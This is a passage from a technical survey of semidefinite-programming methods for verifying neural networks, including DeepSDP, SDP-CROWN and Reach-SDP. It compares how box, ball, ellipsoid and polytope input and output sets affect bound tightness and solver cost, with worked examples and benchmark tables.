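|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled neurons, polytope propagation | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 |
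| Coupled neurons, interval ranges | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 |
| Separate neurons, interval ranges | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 |
| NNV | 332.0 | 255.9 | 268.4 | 308.2 | 305.5 |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 288.4 | 302.5 | 347.2 | 344.1 |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 4,454.8 | 4,657.4 | 4,963.8 | 4,799.3 |

Propagating polytopes gave output ranges 27–30% narrower than solving the same optimization program with interval ranges. CORA, which passes zonotopes from layer to layer and never solves an optimization program for the whole network, gave the widest ranges.

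The computing times are in the opposite order. CORA took 0.16 seconds per network, α-CROWN 3.1 and NNV 5.9. The semidefinite program took 8.3 seconds per output bound with separate neurons, 239 with coupled neurons, and 258 with coupled neurons and the propagated ranges. The 258 seconds don't include the propagation itself. Its time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds at the first layer to 14.2 at the sixth, probably because the programs for later layers contain more neurons. With up to 50 neurons per layer, the directions ±eᵢ alone can require 100 solves, which would take about 24 minutes at the sixth layer if run one at a time. Khalife and colleagues ran the solves for each layer in parallel.

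The rows of the next layer's weight matrix might be better directions than ±eᵢ. If Wᵢ is row i, the input to neuron i of that layer is Wᵢ times the activations, plus a constant, so solving for the directions ±Wᵢ would give the range of that input directly, without the linear programs. By the argument about sums for output polytopes, these ranges could not be looser than those derived from a polytope with other directions, provided the constraints are the same. When the layers are equally wide, this takes no more solves than ±eᵢ. Khalife and colleagues do not report trying it.

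The ranges are also useful outside the semidefinite program. When Khalife and colleagues gave them to α-CROWN, its output ranges became about 33% narrower. A method that splits the input set into smaller parts can compute the ranges once and reuse them for every part, because a range valid for the whole set is valid for each subset. With their combined approach, Khalife and colleagues verified the first property, which requires the first output to stay at or below 1,500, on every network to which that property applies.

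### Cheap linear bounds from balls

Large image classifiers have too many neurons for this approach. The main alternative is linear bound propagation, a family of methods that includes α-CROWN and works backwards from the output. To get a lower bound on cᵀReLU(z), where z contains the inputs to one layer's neurons, we look for a linear function gᵀz + h that is at most cᵀReLU(z) for every possible z. Since z is a linear function of the previous layer's activations, this produces a problem of the same form one layer earlier. At the network's input, only a linear function remains, and its minimum over a ball or box has a simple formula.

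The linear function needs to be valid only for values of z that can occur, so a smaller enclosing set allows a larger constant h. α-CROWN uses a box for this set. *SDP-CROWN* uses a ball with centre ẑ and radius r, and its main theorem gives a valid constant for every slope g and every λ > 0:

h = −½[λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ], where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

The paper derives this formula from a semidefinite relaxation, but it also follows directly from the S-procedure with one multiplier. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − r²) is never positive, so adding it to cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz cannot increase the value. The minimum of the sum over all z is therefore a valid constant. This minimum is easy to compute because the sum splits into separate functions of z₁, z₂ and so on, each made of two parabolas that meet at zero. Adding their minimums gives h. The formula takes almost no time to evaluate,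 and gradient steps find a good λ, so no semidefinite solver is needed.

The paper's worked example is a network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| for inputs in the unit disc around (1, 1). The last hidden layer has the inputs z = (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁), and the output is −max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂). The enclosing ball for z has centre 0 and radius 2. With c = (−1, −1) and g = (−½, −½), both entries of φ are −½, and the formula becomes

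h = −½(4λ + 1/(2λ)),

which is largest at λ = 1/√8, where it equals −√2. The linear part −½(z₁ + z₂) is always zero, so the output is at least −√2 ≈ −1.41. This is the true minimum. Bound propagation with the box [−2, 2]² proves only −2.

A ball centred at zero can reduce the constant h by a factor of up to √n compared with a box, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. This is because the box formula sums the absolute values of the entries of φ, while the ball formula uses the Euclidean length of φ. There is no such general factor for other centres.

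Each layer multiplies the ball's radius by the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ball's centre should be the network's value at the centre of the input ball. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the ReLUs when computing the centre, which can give an invalid ball when some neuron is off at that point.

*SDP-CROWN* reports tests on nine image classifiers, ranging from 994 neurons and about 90,000 parameters to 65,546 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Each test measured the share of 200 images that the network classified correctly and the method proved robust within a given Euclidean distance. On the largest network, which classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, SDP-CROWN reached 63.5% for a radius of 8/255. α-CROWN reached 2.5%, and multiplying the spectral norms of all layers to bound the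 change in the output gave 47.5%. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5%. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image.

A full semidefinite program is still tighter than SDP-CROWN where it is computationally feasible. On the smallest network, it proved 53% of the images robust, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds.

All nine networks were trained to keep their spectral norms small. The balls grow slowly in such networks, so these tests favour SDP-CROWN. The training may also limit what the networks can learn, since the smallest one classifies only 79% of handwritten digits correctly.

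### From balls to tilted ellipsoids

For less regular networks, *SDP-CROWN* can replace the ball with the axis-aligned ellipsoid described earlier and intersect it with the box of neuron ranges. The box adds one multiplier per neuron, but the problem still splits into separate functions of one variable, so h still has a formula. The ellipsoid cuts off most of the box's corners in high dimensions, and the box limits each neuron more tightly.

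But an axis-aligned ellipsoid still doesn't capture any tilt in the true set. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* how much wider this can make the enclosure. In rescaled coordinates, the enclosure is too wide in the true set's narrowest direction by a factor equal to the ratio of the weight matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. This ratio is very large if the matrix nearly flattens the set.

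They therefore keep the exact linear image, the set of all z = Wx + b with x in the previous ellipsoid, alongside the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid. The image links the neurons to each other, so the problem no longer splits into separate functions, and handling it exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace this constraint with a stricter condition that takes little computation to check. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They use a scaled version of this test, with the scaling set by the optimiser.

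The following table compares the share of images proven robust. "Attack limit" is the share that survived the attacks, and no valid method can prove a larger share robust.

| Network and radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small spectral norms, 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small spectral norms, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
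| MNIST, ordinary spectral norms, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary spectral norms, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% |

On the two networks with ordinary spectral norms, the new method took about 4 and 25 seconds per image. Splitting into cases raised its results there to 96.5% and 49%.

The gains come partly from how the slope g is chosen. Chiu and colleagues let the optimiser choose it freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes it from α-CROWN. On the networks with small spectral norms, both methods pass the same balls between layers, so the shape does not explain the improvement. On the others, Chiu and colleagues use the exact image only for the first layer, where the input set is a true ball. Separate tests on these networks showed that the free slope tightened the bounds and that the exact image then tightened them further.

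### Repeating the enclosure over time

In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced Reach-SDP, which applies DeepSDP to controllers by passing sets from one time step to the next. At each step, a semidefinite program encloses all possible next states in a polytope or ellipsoid, which becomes the input set for the following step. Each program therefore contains only one copy of the network, however many steps the analysis covers. Reach-SDP also accounts for limits on the controller's commands, such as a maximum thrust, by adding two ReLU layers, one for the lower limit and one for the upper.

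Hu and colleagues' first example has two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The position starts between 2.5 and 3 and the velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. The task is to prove that both lie between −0.25 and 0.25 after six steps, without the system leaving its permitted range. They used the octagon with fixed face directions at every step, which takes 48 solves. The octagons stayed close to the exact reachable sets, and the proof succeeded.

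The second example is a quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables. Its initial states form an ellipsoid with semi-axes of 0.05 for the positions and 0.01 for the velocities, and the analysis covers ten steps of 0.1 seconds. This example uses ellipsoids instead of polytopes. The stated reason is that good face directions are very hard to find in higher dimensions, while ellipsoids "scale better". The ten steps take 10 solves with ellipsoids, compared with 720 for polytopes with all axis and diagonal directions.

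Both examples are short, and both controllers steer the system towards a target. If the controlled system brings nearby states closer together, it also shrinks the set of extra points from earlier enclosures, which can limit the wrapping effect. Even tiny errors grow over a long run if the system drives nearby states apart. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) encloses a single trajectory in intervals to track rounding errors. For one solution over 1,000 steps, the calculation needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times what standard double precision provides.

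## How the choice of shape changes tightness

A certified bound can exceed the true maximum for two reasons. Enclosing the input set X in a simpler shape X̃ makes the bound cover inputs that were never in X, which causes shape loss. Solving a semidefinite program instead of the exact problem causes relaxation loss. If f* is the true maximum of an output over X, f̃* the true maximum over X̃, and d the program's bound for X̃, then

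d − f* = (f̃* − f*) + (d − f̃*).

The first bracket is the shape loss and the second is the relaxation loss. Better constraints on the neurons can reduce the relaxation loss but not the shape loss.

### Measuring both losses on one small network

Let w₁, w₂, w₃ be three unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart, with w₁ = (1, 0). Neuron i takes the input zᵢ = wᵢᵀx and outputs yᵢ = max(0, zᵢ), and the network returns y₁ + y₂ + y₃. Since the three zᵢ add up to zero, the network's output is half of |z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃|. Its true maximum is 1 on the unit disc and 1.366 on the square [−1, 1]², reached at the corner (1, 1).

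On the square, DeepSDP proves a bound of 1.5:

3/2 − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = ⅜(1 − x₁²) + ⅜(1 − x₂²) + Σ[yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + ¼(2yᵢ − zᵢ − 1)²].

The method cannot prove a bound below 1.5 for the square. If we take the square's four corners as inputs and pretend that each neuron outputs ½ + zᵢ/2, then on average these points satisfy all the neuron constraints, including the pairwise ones, and the three outputs add up to 1.5. The corners also lie in the disc of radius √2, so the bound for that disc is 1.5 too. Because the network has no biases, shrinking the disc to radius 1 divides the bound by √2.

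| Input set | True maximum | DeepSDP bound | Relaxation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit disc | 1 | 1.061 | 0.061 |
| Square [−1, 1]² | 1.366 | 1.5 | 0.134 |
| Disc of radius √2 | 1.414 | 1.5 | 0.086 |

If the real input set is the unit disc, enclosing it in the square makes the bound 0.5 too high, with 0.366 from shape loss and 0.134 from relaxation loss. Encoding the disc directly reduces the error to 0.061.

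Suppose the real input set is the square and we replace it with the disc around it. The shape loss is 0.048, but the bound stays at 1.5 because the relaxation loss falls by the same amount. Comparing only the two bounds would hide the effect of the shape. A proper experiment needs both the true maximum and the program's bound for each set.

Enclosing the box in a larger set can give a better bound than the diagonal family. For x₁x₂ on [0, 1]², the diagonal family gives a lower bound of −1/8, while a tilted ellipse around the square gives −1/12. By the S-lemma, all of the ellipse's remaining error is shape loss. The smallest ball around a box can never improve on the diagonal family's bound, because the ball's inequality already follows from that family.

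On larger networks, the true maxima may be too hard to compute, but an attack that searches for bad inputs can still help bound the losses. If an attack on X reaches the value v, the relaxation loss on X is at most the certified bound minus v. If an attack on X̃ reaches a value above the certified bound for X, the shape loss is at least the difference.

### Swapping boxes and balls

For a linear function cᵀx, we can calculate the shape loss in any dimension. The maximum over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is ‖c‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of c. The smallest ball around the box has radius √n, so the maximum over the ball is √n‖c‖₂. The ratio of the ball's maximum to the box's is 1 if all entries of c have the same absolute value, and √n if c points along an axis. This calculation also covers a network in which each neuron stays either on or off over both sets, with c as the network's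 gradient.

The opposite swap encloses the unit ball in [−1, 1]ⁿ and changes the maximum from ‖c‖₂ to ‖c‖₁. The maximum stays the same when c points along an axis and grows by a factor of √n when c points along a diagonal. *SDP-CROWN* explains that box-based methods do badly on Euclidean perturbations because the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

The two swaps have the same worst case but differ greatly in a typical direction. If the entries of c are independent standard normal variables and n is large, ‖c‖₁ is about 0.8n and ‖c‖₂ is about √n. Replacing the box with a ball then raises the maximum by about 25%, however large n is. Replacing the ball with a box multiplies the maximum by about 0.8√n, which is about 22 for an image with 784 pixels.

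Real gradients may be far from typical in this sense. If only 100 of the 784 pixels matter, all equally, replacing the box with a ball loosens the bound by a factor of 2.8, and replacing the ball with a box loosens it by a factor of 10. Both factors apply to the change from the output at the centre, not to the output itself.

Comparing volumes overstates these losses. The ball around the box has 1.57 times the box's volume for n = 2 and about 249 times for n = 10, and in high dimensions the ratio roughly doubles with each added dimension. But for n = 10, no linear bound grows by more than a factor of 3.2.

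The same comparison is possible for a layer of ReLUs in one special case, when the neuron inputs fill a ball centred at zero. The constant h from *SDP-CROWN*, with the best λ, is then the largest valid one for its slope. The usual constant for the surrounding box is also the largest valid one, because each neuron can reach its worst value independently. Neither constant has any relaxation loss, so the difference between them is entirely shape loss.

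Shape loss therefore accounts for the whole difference between the ball's constant of −1.41 and the box's −2 in the earlier example of −|x₁ − x₂|.

### What John's theorem says about output ellipsoids

The ball around a box shows how loose an ellipsoid can be, and Fritz John's theorem limits this looseness for every bounded convex set with interior points. In n dimensions, the smallest-volume ellipsoid containing such a set fits inside it when shrunk towards the ellipsoid's centre by a factor of n. If the set is symmetric about a point, a factor of √n is enough.

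The smallest ellipsoid containing the convex hull of f(X) therefore overstates how far the outputs extend from the ellipsoid's centre by at most a factor of n_y, the number of outputs. This bound doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. For six outputs it is 6, or about 2.4 if the hull is symmetric.

The triangle from the two-neuron example reaches the limit. Its smallest enclosing ellipse is centred at (⅓, ⅓), where y₁ + y₂ = ⅔. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 1, but the ellipse allows 4/3, so it extends twice as far from the centre as the triangle does in that direction.

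Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have no such guarantee. A thin set along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has almost no width in the direction (1, −1), but the box around it is as wide in that direction as along the diagonal. The ratio of the box's width to the set's width in that direction grows without limit as the set gets thinner. The same can happen with any fixed list of face directions that omits the direction in which the set is thin.

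John's theorem doesn't bound relaxation loss, though. In one dimension its factor is 1, because the smallest ellipsoid around an interval is the interval itself. Without range constraints, the program returned [−1, 1] for a neuron whose outputs fill [0, 1], so the doubling in width came entirely from relaxation loss. The theorem also compares the ellipsoid with the convex hull, so it doesn't limit the volume that the hull adds to a nonconvex reachable set.

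### Relaxation loss with the shape held fixed

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues measured relaxation loss alone in a test on random networks. The input set was a ten-dimensional box, which the diagonal constraints describe exactly. The output was a single number, so there was no output shape to choose. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each depth.

| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite program | Linear program |
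|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |

DeepSDP's average relaxation loss was 0.05 with one layer and 0.48 with two, or 5% and 24% of the true maximum. The linear program, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities, had a loss more than ten times as large at both depths. Adding a constant to the output would change the percentages without changing the loss. Comparing the loss with the difference between the true maximum and the output at the centre of the box would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report that output.

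"Relaxation loss" here includes any loss from the input constraints. The diagonal family describes the box exactly but isn't complete, so part of the 0.48 could come from the input block and the rest from the neurons. Deeper networks have no exact values to compare against, so nobody knows how much of the growth in DeepSDP's bounds is relaxation loss.

*SDP-CROWN* reports a similar comparison for a ball of inputs, on its smallest image classifier. A linear program and a full semidefinite program used the same ball and the same neuron ranges. The linear program proved 9% of the images robust, and the semidefinite program proved 53%. Attacks showed that at most 54% could be robust, so the looseness of the semidefinite relaxation left at most 1% of the images undecided.

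Lan and colleagues report that tighter relaxations also helped on larger networks, raising the share of cases proven robust from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000 nodes and from 35% to 70% on networks of about 1,000. Their method changes the constraints inside the program, not the shape of the input set.

### When is the program exact?

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (April 2025), Azuma, Kim and Yamashita look for cases without relaxation loss. They study the dual of DeepSDP. The unknown in this dual is a matrix of averages like those in the averaging arguments. If an optimal matrix has rank one, the averages come from a single point, which is a real run of the network. The dual then gives the true optimum, and so does DeepSDP whenever the two programs have the same optimal value.

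The network has one neuron, y = max(0, x + b⁰), with x in an interval centred at x̂. The condition is x̂ ≥ −b⁰, so x + b⁰ is nonnegative at the centre of the interval.

A direct calculation shows that, without this condition, the program's upper bound on y can be too high. Let the neuron's input z range over [m − r, m + r]. The bound is exact if m ≥ 0 or r ≥ 2|m|. Otherwise it is r²/(4|m|), which is too high. For z in [−2, 0], for instance, the program allows an output of ¼, although the true output is always 0. The preliminary interval pass would fix this case by setting y = 0.

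The loss can also occur when the neuron does switch. For z in [−2.5, 0.5], the true maximum is 0.5, but the neuron constraints and the input constraint prove only 9/16:

9/16 − y = ¼(9/4 − (z + 1)²) + y(z − y) + ¼(2y − z − 1)².

Adding the range constraint y(½ − y) ≥ 0 restores the exact bound, though with a single neuron that constraint already contains the answer.

**One layer with a box and diagonal weights.** The theorem requires W⁰ to be the identity matrix and every coordinate to satisfy the single-neuron condition, x̂ᵢ ≥ −bᵢ⁰. Rescaling the inputs extends it to other diagonal matrices with nonzero diagonal entries. Each neuron has only one input, so the problem splits into one-neuron problems, and adding their certificates gives a certificate for the whole layer.

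Requiring every neuron to have its own input is very restrictive, since the point of a hidden layer is usually to combine inputs. Networks that meet this condition also don't need a semidefinite program. Interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of any linear function of their outputs, because each term can reach its extreme independently.

The theorem for one layer with an ellipsoid is false as stated. According to it, DeepSDP is always exact for one hidden layer when the input set is a ball. It would be the most useful of the three theorems if it were true, because it allows neurons to combine inputs. The three-neuron network is a counterexample. On the unit disc, its output never exceeds 1, but the program can't prove a bound below 1.061. Every neuron even satisfies the single-neuron condition, because all the biases are zero and the disc is centred at zero.

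*SDP-CROWN* proves exactness in a narrower case, where the ball is centred at zero and the weight matrix is the identity. Rotating a centred ball doesn't change it, so the result extends to neurons without biases whose weight vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The three weight vectors in the counterexample are equally long, but three vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. Similarly, a layer with more neurons than inputs never meets this condition.

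### Zhang's results for Euclidean distance

Zhang had already used the rank-one test in 2020, for the problem of finding the input closest to x̂ whose output lies within a distance r of a target t. For one hidden layer without biases, the relaxation is exact under either of two conditions:

- r ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − t‖₂. Here x̂ itself already reaches the target ball, so the answer is zero.
- r < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − t‖_∞ < t_min²/(2rκ), where t_min is the smallest entry of t and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞.

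In κ, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, κ equals 1 and the radius has to be below a quarter of t_min.

The second condition is broader than the theorem for boxes because it allows neurons to combine inputs. But the matrix WWᵀ must be invertible, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. Every entry of t must also be positive. At a typical input of a trained network some neurons are off, so if t is the layer's output there, t_min is zero and the condition fails. The condition is only sufficient, so the relaxation can still be exact when it fails.

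Zhang tested this on handwritten digits, with 1,000 problems for each setting. For a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in every case when the test covered only the first layer, and in none when it covered two or more layers.

One reason for the difference is that a second layer can add relaxation loss even when it doesn't change the output. Zhang's example is max(0, max(0, x)), which always equals max(0, x). For an input in [−2.5, 0.5], the neuron constraints gave an upper bound of 0.5625 with one ReLU. With a second ReLU, we can't prove a bound below 0.656 using only each neuron's own constraints, although the true maximum is still 0.5.

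Safety claims usually involve a half-space of outputs instead of a ball. A half-space is the limit of a ball as its radius grows to infinity, and the second condition fails long before that limit. Zhang found the half-space version generally loose even for a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. This is further evidence against the theorem for balls, because if DeepSDP were exact for every input ball and every half-space, the largest radius it certified would equal the true distance to the half-space, and Zhang's relaxation would have no gap there.

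### Comparisons that change only the shape

Very few experiments vary the shape while keeping the network and the activation constraints fixed. Fazlyab and colleagues compare different relaxations on the same box. Hu and colleagues use octagons for one system and ellipsoids for another, so their results don't show which shape is tighter for either system.

*SDP-CROWN* comes closest to a direct comparison of shapes for input sets and the sets inside a network. It takes its slopes from α-CROWN but replaces the constants computed from boxes with constants computed from balls. Averaged over 90 problems on each of three networks, the box constants became much worse as the input radius grew, especially on the larger networks, while the ball constants changed far less. On the paper's nine classifiers, α-CROWN proved 0% to 24.5% of the images robust, and SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% to 81.5%.

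This is strong evidence that boxes are a poor choice for Euclidean perturbations, but it doesn't measure shape loss precisely, because the ball constants can also include relaxation loss when the balls inside the network aren't centred at zero. Chiu and colleagues' test, which added the exact linear image after freeing the slope, is a cleaner comparison.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives a theoretical comparison for networks with one hidden layer. It bounds the *formal Lipschitz constant*, which is the largest size the network's gradient could have if every on-off pattern of the neurons were possible. The output can differ from its value at the centre of the input set by at most this constant times the set's radius. The gradient's size is its Euclidean length for a ball and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for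 a box.

Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for both shapes. A semidefinite program overstates it by at most a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 for a ball and by at most Grothendieck's constant for a box. The exact value of Grothendieck's constant is unknown, but it is below 1.783. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor for a ball unless P = NP. The same is true for a box if we also assume the unique games conjecture, a statement about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

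On the three-neuron network, the programs of Wang and colleagues give 1.061 for the ball and 1.5 for the box, the same values as DeepSDP. The true constants are 1 and 1.366, so the programs overstate them by 6% and 10%, far below the worst-case limits. Those limits cover only the relaxation loss relative to the formal constant. The formal constant can itself be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because some on-off patterns may never occur.

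For output sets, the closest comparison is in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026), which doesn't involve neural networks. It fits balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes to sampled trajectories of a system with unknown dynamics, and studies how each shape trades size against the probability of containing a new trajectory. Because it fits the sets directly to samples, the comparison involves no relaxation of a network, but the guarantees are only probabilistic. A similar test for DeepSDP would enclose the outputs of one small network in several shapes and compare each certified set with the smallest set of the same shape that contains them.

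## How the choice of shape changes the size of the program

The shapes of the input and output sets affect the order of the matrix inequality (its number of rows), the number of unknown multipliers, the number of programs to solve, and the sparsity of the matrix (how many of its entries are always zero).

The order of the matrix inequality is the length of the stacked vector v = [x; x¹; …; xᴸ; 1], which is n_x + n + 1 for n_x inputs and n hidden neurons. Boxes, polytopes and ellipsoids all give the same order because the input set enters through the matrix P, which has n_x + 1 rows for every shape.

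The flight controller has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 4 outputs, so the order is 27 + 128 + 1 = 156. If its neurons were ReLUs, each with its own three facts, they would need 3 × 128 = 384 multipliers. Its actual tanh neurons, with nine inequalities each, need 9 × 128 = 1,152.

### Counting the unknowns

The table gives the number of unknowns that describe the input set, both for this network and for one that has the same hidden layers but takes a 784-pixel image as input (order 913). The polytope is the same box written with two faces per input, and the zonotope has q = 10 generators.

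| Input set | Unknowns | 27 inputs | 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | n_x | 27 | 784 |
| Polytope with m faces | m(m − 1)/2 | 1,431 | 1,228,528 |
| Ellipsoid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zonotope, absorbed | q | 10 | 10 |
| Zonotope, auxiliary inequality | (n_x + 1)(n_x + 2)/2 + q | 416 | 308,515 |

Zonotopes are the exception to the rule about the order, because absorbing the generators into the first layer replaces n_x by q. The order falls from 156 to 139 here, and from 913 to 139 for the image. It would rise if there were more generators than inputs. The auxiliary form keeps the order at 156, leaves every entry of P unknown, and has a second matrix inequality of order q + 1 = 11.

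P has only 406 distinct entries, so by Carathéodory's theorem any P that the products can generate needs at most 406 of the polytope's 1,431 multipliers. We don't know in advance which ones, so the solver has to handle all of them. Even the simplest bounded polytope in 27 dimensions has 28 faces and therefore 378 multipliers, about as many as all the neurons together.

On the output side, each half-space direction has its own program, and the half-space adds one unknown and no rows to it. An ellipsoid needs only a single program, but it adds n_y(n_y + 3)/2 unknowns for A and b, and its Schur complement adds n_y rows. With four outputs, the ellipsoid adds 14 unknowns and brings the order of the matrix to 160. With ten outputs, it would add 65 unknowns and ten rows.

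### What the solver's time depends on

The usual solvers are interior-point methods, which typically take a few dozen steps to approach the optimum. Each step involves setting up and solving a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown. For an N × N matrix and p unknowns, setting up the system takes on the order of pN³ + p²N² operations, and solving it takes on the order of p³. These counts assume full matrices. A solver that exploits zeros does less work, so the following ratios are only a rough guide.

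| Program | Order | Unknowns | Work per step, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box input, half-space output | 156 | 412 | 1 |
| Ellipsoid input | 156 | 386 | 0.9 |
| Box written as a 54-face polytope | 156 | 1,816 | 16 |
| Ellipsoid output | 160 | 425 | 1.1 |
| Twice as many inputs | 183 | 439 | 1.6 |
| Twice as many hidden neurons | 284 | 796 | 12 |

Replacing a box with an ellipsoid removes only 26 of 412 unknowns. Hidden neurons usually account for most of the program's size because they outnumber the inputs and each adds a row and at least three multipliers, while each input of a box adds a row and one multiplier. Including the pairwise constraints for all 128 neurons adds another 8,128 multipliers, and then even the 54-face polytope has little effect on the total.

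Timings by Khalife and colleagues on random tanh networks are consistent with this. With six hidden layers of 64 neurons, going from 10 to 40 inputs raised the total time from 301 to 378 seconds. With 10 inputs, going from two layers of 16 neurons to six layers of 64 raised it from 0.59 to 301 seconds. Adding inputs had the largest effect, proportionally, in the smallest network, where the time nearly tripled as the inputs grew to 40, more than the network's 32 neurons.

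The same experiments also show the effect of multipliers alone. When Khalife and colleagues described each tanh neuron with two inequalities instead of nine, the order stayed the same, but the time on the largest network fell from 378 to 17.6 seconds. The number of unknowns fell by a factor of about 4.3 and the time by a factor of about 21, so the time grew roughly with the square of the number of unknowns. A polytope with many faces should slow the solver down in the same way. (The cheaper neuron description had its own price, since the output intervals came out 39–95% wider across the networks tested.)

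### The input block

The rows and columns of the matrix that belong to the inputs form its top left block, here of size 27 × 27. For ReLU networks with a half-space claim, usually only the input constraints multiply one input by another, so the block is the top left part of P:

- −Γ for a box, which is diagonal
- −μAᵀA for an ellipsoid, which is diagonal for a ball but usually full for a rotated ellipsoid
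- HᵀΓH for a polytope, which is usually full.

If a negative semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the rest of that row must also be zero. So if γᵢ = 0 for some input i of a box, every entry that links input i to a neuron must be zero, and the solver can't use the ReLU equation of any first-layer neuron that takes this input. Only the input set can make the diagonal entries for the inputs negative, and the pair-selection heuristic fails on a box because it drops the only products that do this.

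Some additions to the program fill the block even when the input set is a box. A range constraint on the input z of a first-layer neuron, (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0, contains z² and therefore products of different inputs. The equation (y − z)² = 0, which Fazlyab and colleagues allow for a neuron that is always on, also contains z². A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero, satisfies (y − az)(y − z) = 0, which contains az². Range constraints on the neuron's output y do not change the block.

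With a box, about 6,100 of the 12,246 distinct entries in the 27-input network's matrix can be nonzero, and a full input block adds only 351. For the image network, a full input block raises the share of entries that can be nonzero from 13% to 87%.

Substituting x = c + Bu, where u lies in the unit ball, makes a rotated ellipsoid's block diagonal. The block becomes −μI, and the rotation moves into the first layer's weights. Absorbing a zonotope's generators into those weights also makes the block diagonal, because the new input set is a cube. General polytopes have no such substitution.

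### Splitting the matrix by layers

Zeros in the matrix help most when they allow us to replace one large matrix inequality with several small ones. The single-neuron proof from the beginning is a small example. Its final matrix has a zero linking x to the constant 1, and it splits into two parts:

[−1 1 0; 1 −2 1; 0 1 −1] = [−1 1 0; 1 −1 0; 0 0 0] + [0 0 0; 0 −1 1; 0 1 −1].

Each part involves only two of the three variables and is negative semidefinite. The parts split the diagonal entry −2 for the shared variable y.

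Whether this works in general depends on a graph with one point per row of the matrix and a line between two points if their shared entry can be nonzero. The graph is *chordal* if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that aren't neighbours on the loop. A *maximal clique* is a set of points that are all connected to each other, and to which no other point can be added. A matrix with a chordal graph is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, each with nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of one maximal clique. If the graph isn't chordal, we can add lines until it is, by treating some zeros as if they could be nonzero.

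*Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2021) applies this idea to DeepSDP and reports a significant speed-up without loss of accuracy. The idea works because each layer of a network connects only to its neighbours. If the claim concerns only the output, each clique contains two neighbouring layers and the constant 1. For our network, the matrix of order 156 splits into one of order 27 + 64 + 1 = 92 and one of order 64 + 64 + 1 = 129.

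Splitting the matrix helps little in so shallow a network. The sum of the cubed orders, a rough measure of the work on the matrices themselves, falls by only 23%. The two parts also share 65 rows, and the solver has to divide the 2,145 distinct entries in those rows between them. There are five times as many of these entries as there were unknowns in the original program. With ten hidden layers of 64 neurons, the full matrix would have order 668, the largest part would still have order 129, and the sum of the cubes would fall by a factor of 15.

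*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) extends the method to claims that involve both input and output, such as ‖f(x)‖₂ ≤ κ‖x‖₂. Such a claim can link the first layer to the last, which closes the chain of layers into a loop. The paper makes the graph chordal by adding the last hidden layer to every clique. A network with L hidden layers then gives L − 1 cliques, so our network, which has two hidden layers, gives only one clique and can't be split.

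The split program, Chordal-DeepSDP, provably gives the same answers as the unsplit one. A second version sets some further matrix entries to zero and splits most parts again. Any proof it finds is valid, and it lost no accuracy in the reported experiments, but it is not known whether it can always match the first version.

The paper's experiments use networks trained to predict one time step of a cart balancing a pole. Applying such a network t times in a row gives a network t times as deep. With layers of 40 neurons, unsplit DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory at three steps (12 hidden layers, a matrix of order 485) on a server with 692 GB. In the plots, both split versions run much faster than unsplit DeepSDP on networks with layers of 10 neurons, but the paper gives no overall speed-up factor.

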